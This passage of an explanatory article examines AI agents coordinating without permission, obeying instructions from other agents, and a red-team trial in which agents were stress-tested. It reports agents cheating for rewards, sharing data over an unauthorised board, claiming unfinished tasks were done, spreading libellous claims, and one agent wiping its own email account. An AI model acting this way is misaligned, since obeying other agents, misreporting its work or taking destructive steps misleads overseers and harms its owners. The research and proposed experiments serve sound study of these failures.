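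The training records don't establish the cause either. Serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common over one training run that contributed to the main model. But agents in training sometimes earned rewards by cheating, and messages from other agents could help them cheat. So they might have learned to use the board because doing so led to rewards, even without any training under an orchestrator.

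To test OpenAI's explanation, researchers could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one practises working under an orchestrator, and then send both the same improper instruction from an unknown agent. The result would support the explanation only if the copy with that practice obeyed more often. The researchers should also put the instruction in an ordinary web page. If the model obeys it just as readily there, the problem is a general weakness for planted instructions rather than special deference to other agents.

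Comparing developers would help too. Anderson notes that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission. Their behavior would count against OpenAI's explanation if Anthropic doesn't train its models under an orchestrator, but Anderson thinks Anthropic probably does.

OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Even if the new training works, that wouldn't prove that orchestrator training caused the problem, since it might work whatever the cause. The new training could also make honest agents ignore useful warnings from one another.

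The agents tried to establish who could give orders. After one accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing important messages, and at least 19 had published keys by 13 July. But one agent acted on a signed instruction, apparently without checking the signature. Even a valid signature wouldn't have given the sender authority over the others.

### A trial in which agents had owners to ask

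In an earlier trial, each agent had a human owner it could reach through the chat service Discord, where some of the agents could also talk to each other. For *Agents of Chaos*, in February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and control of a virtual computer, and let twenty AI researchers try to break them for two weeks. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

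These agents handled routine email alone but referred unusual cases and suspicious messages to their owners. They asked for instructions so often that the researchers were surprised by how little they did on their own. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, an agent with "No user" gave up on reporting. Having a known person to contact may explain the difference, but so may the models, the tasks or the five months between the cases. A much better comparison would give half of the agents in an ExploitGym test a working button for reaching a human.

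Shapira and colleagues report that agents passed unsafe practices to one another and shared libellous claims, even though they had owners. An agent that receives such a claim may mistake it for a genuine warning, so agents that talk more about misconduct can also spread false accusations.

Their reports about their own work were unreliable too. In several cases, an agent said it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One agent, Ash, agreed to keep a secret for someone who wasn't its owner. When that person pressed it to delete an email about the secret, Ash reset its whole email account and lost access to it, without properly checking that the secret was gone. A sincere warning from an agent like this could still be wrong about what had happened.

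Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. People also started most of the agents' actions, often to cause trouble. The trial therefore can't show how often agents acting on their own would pass on a bad practice or correctly warn one another about it.
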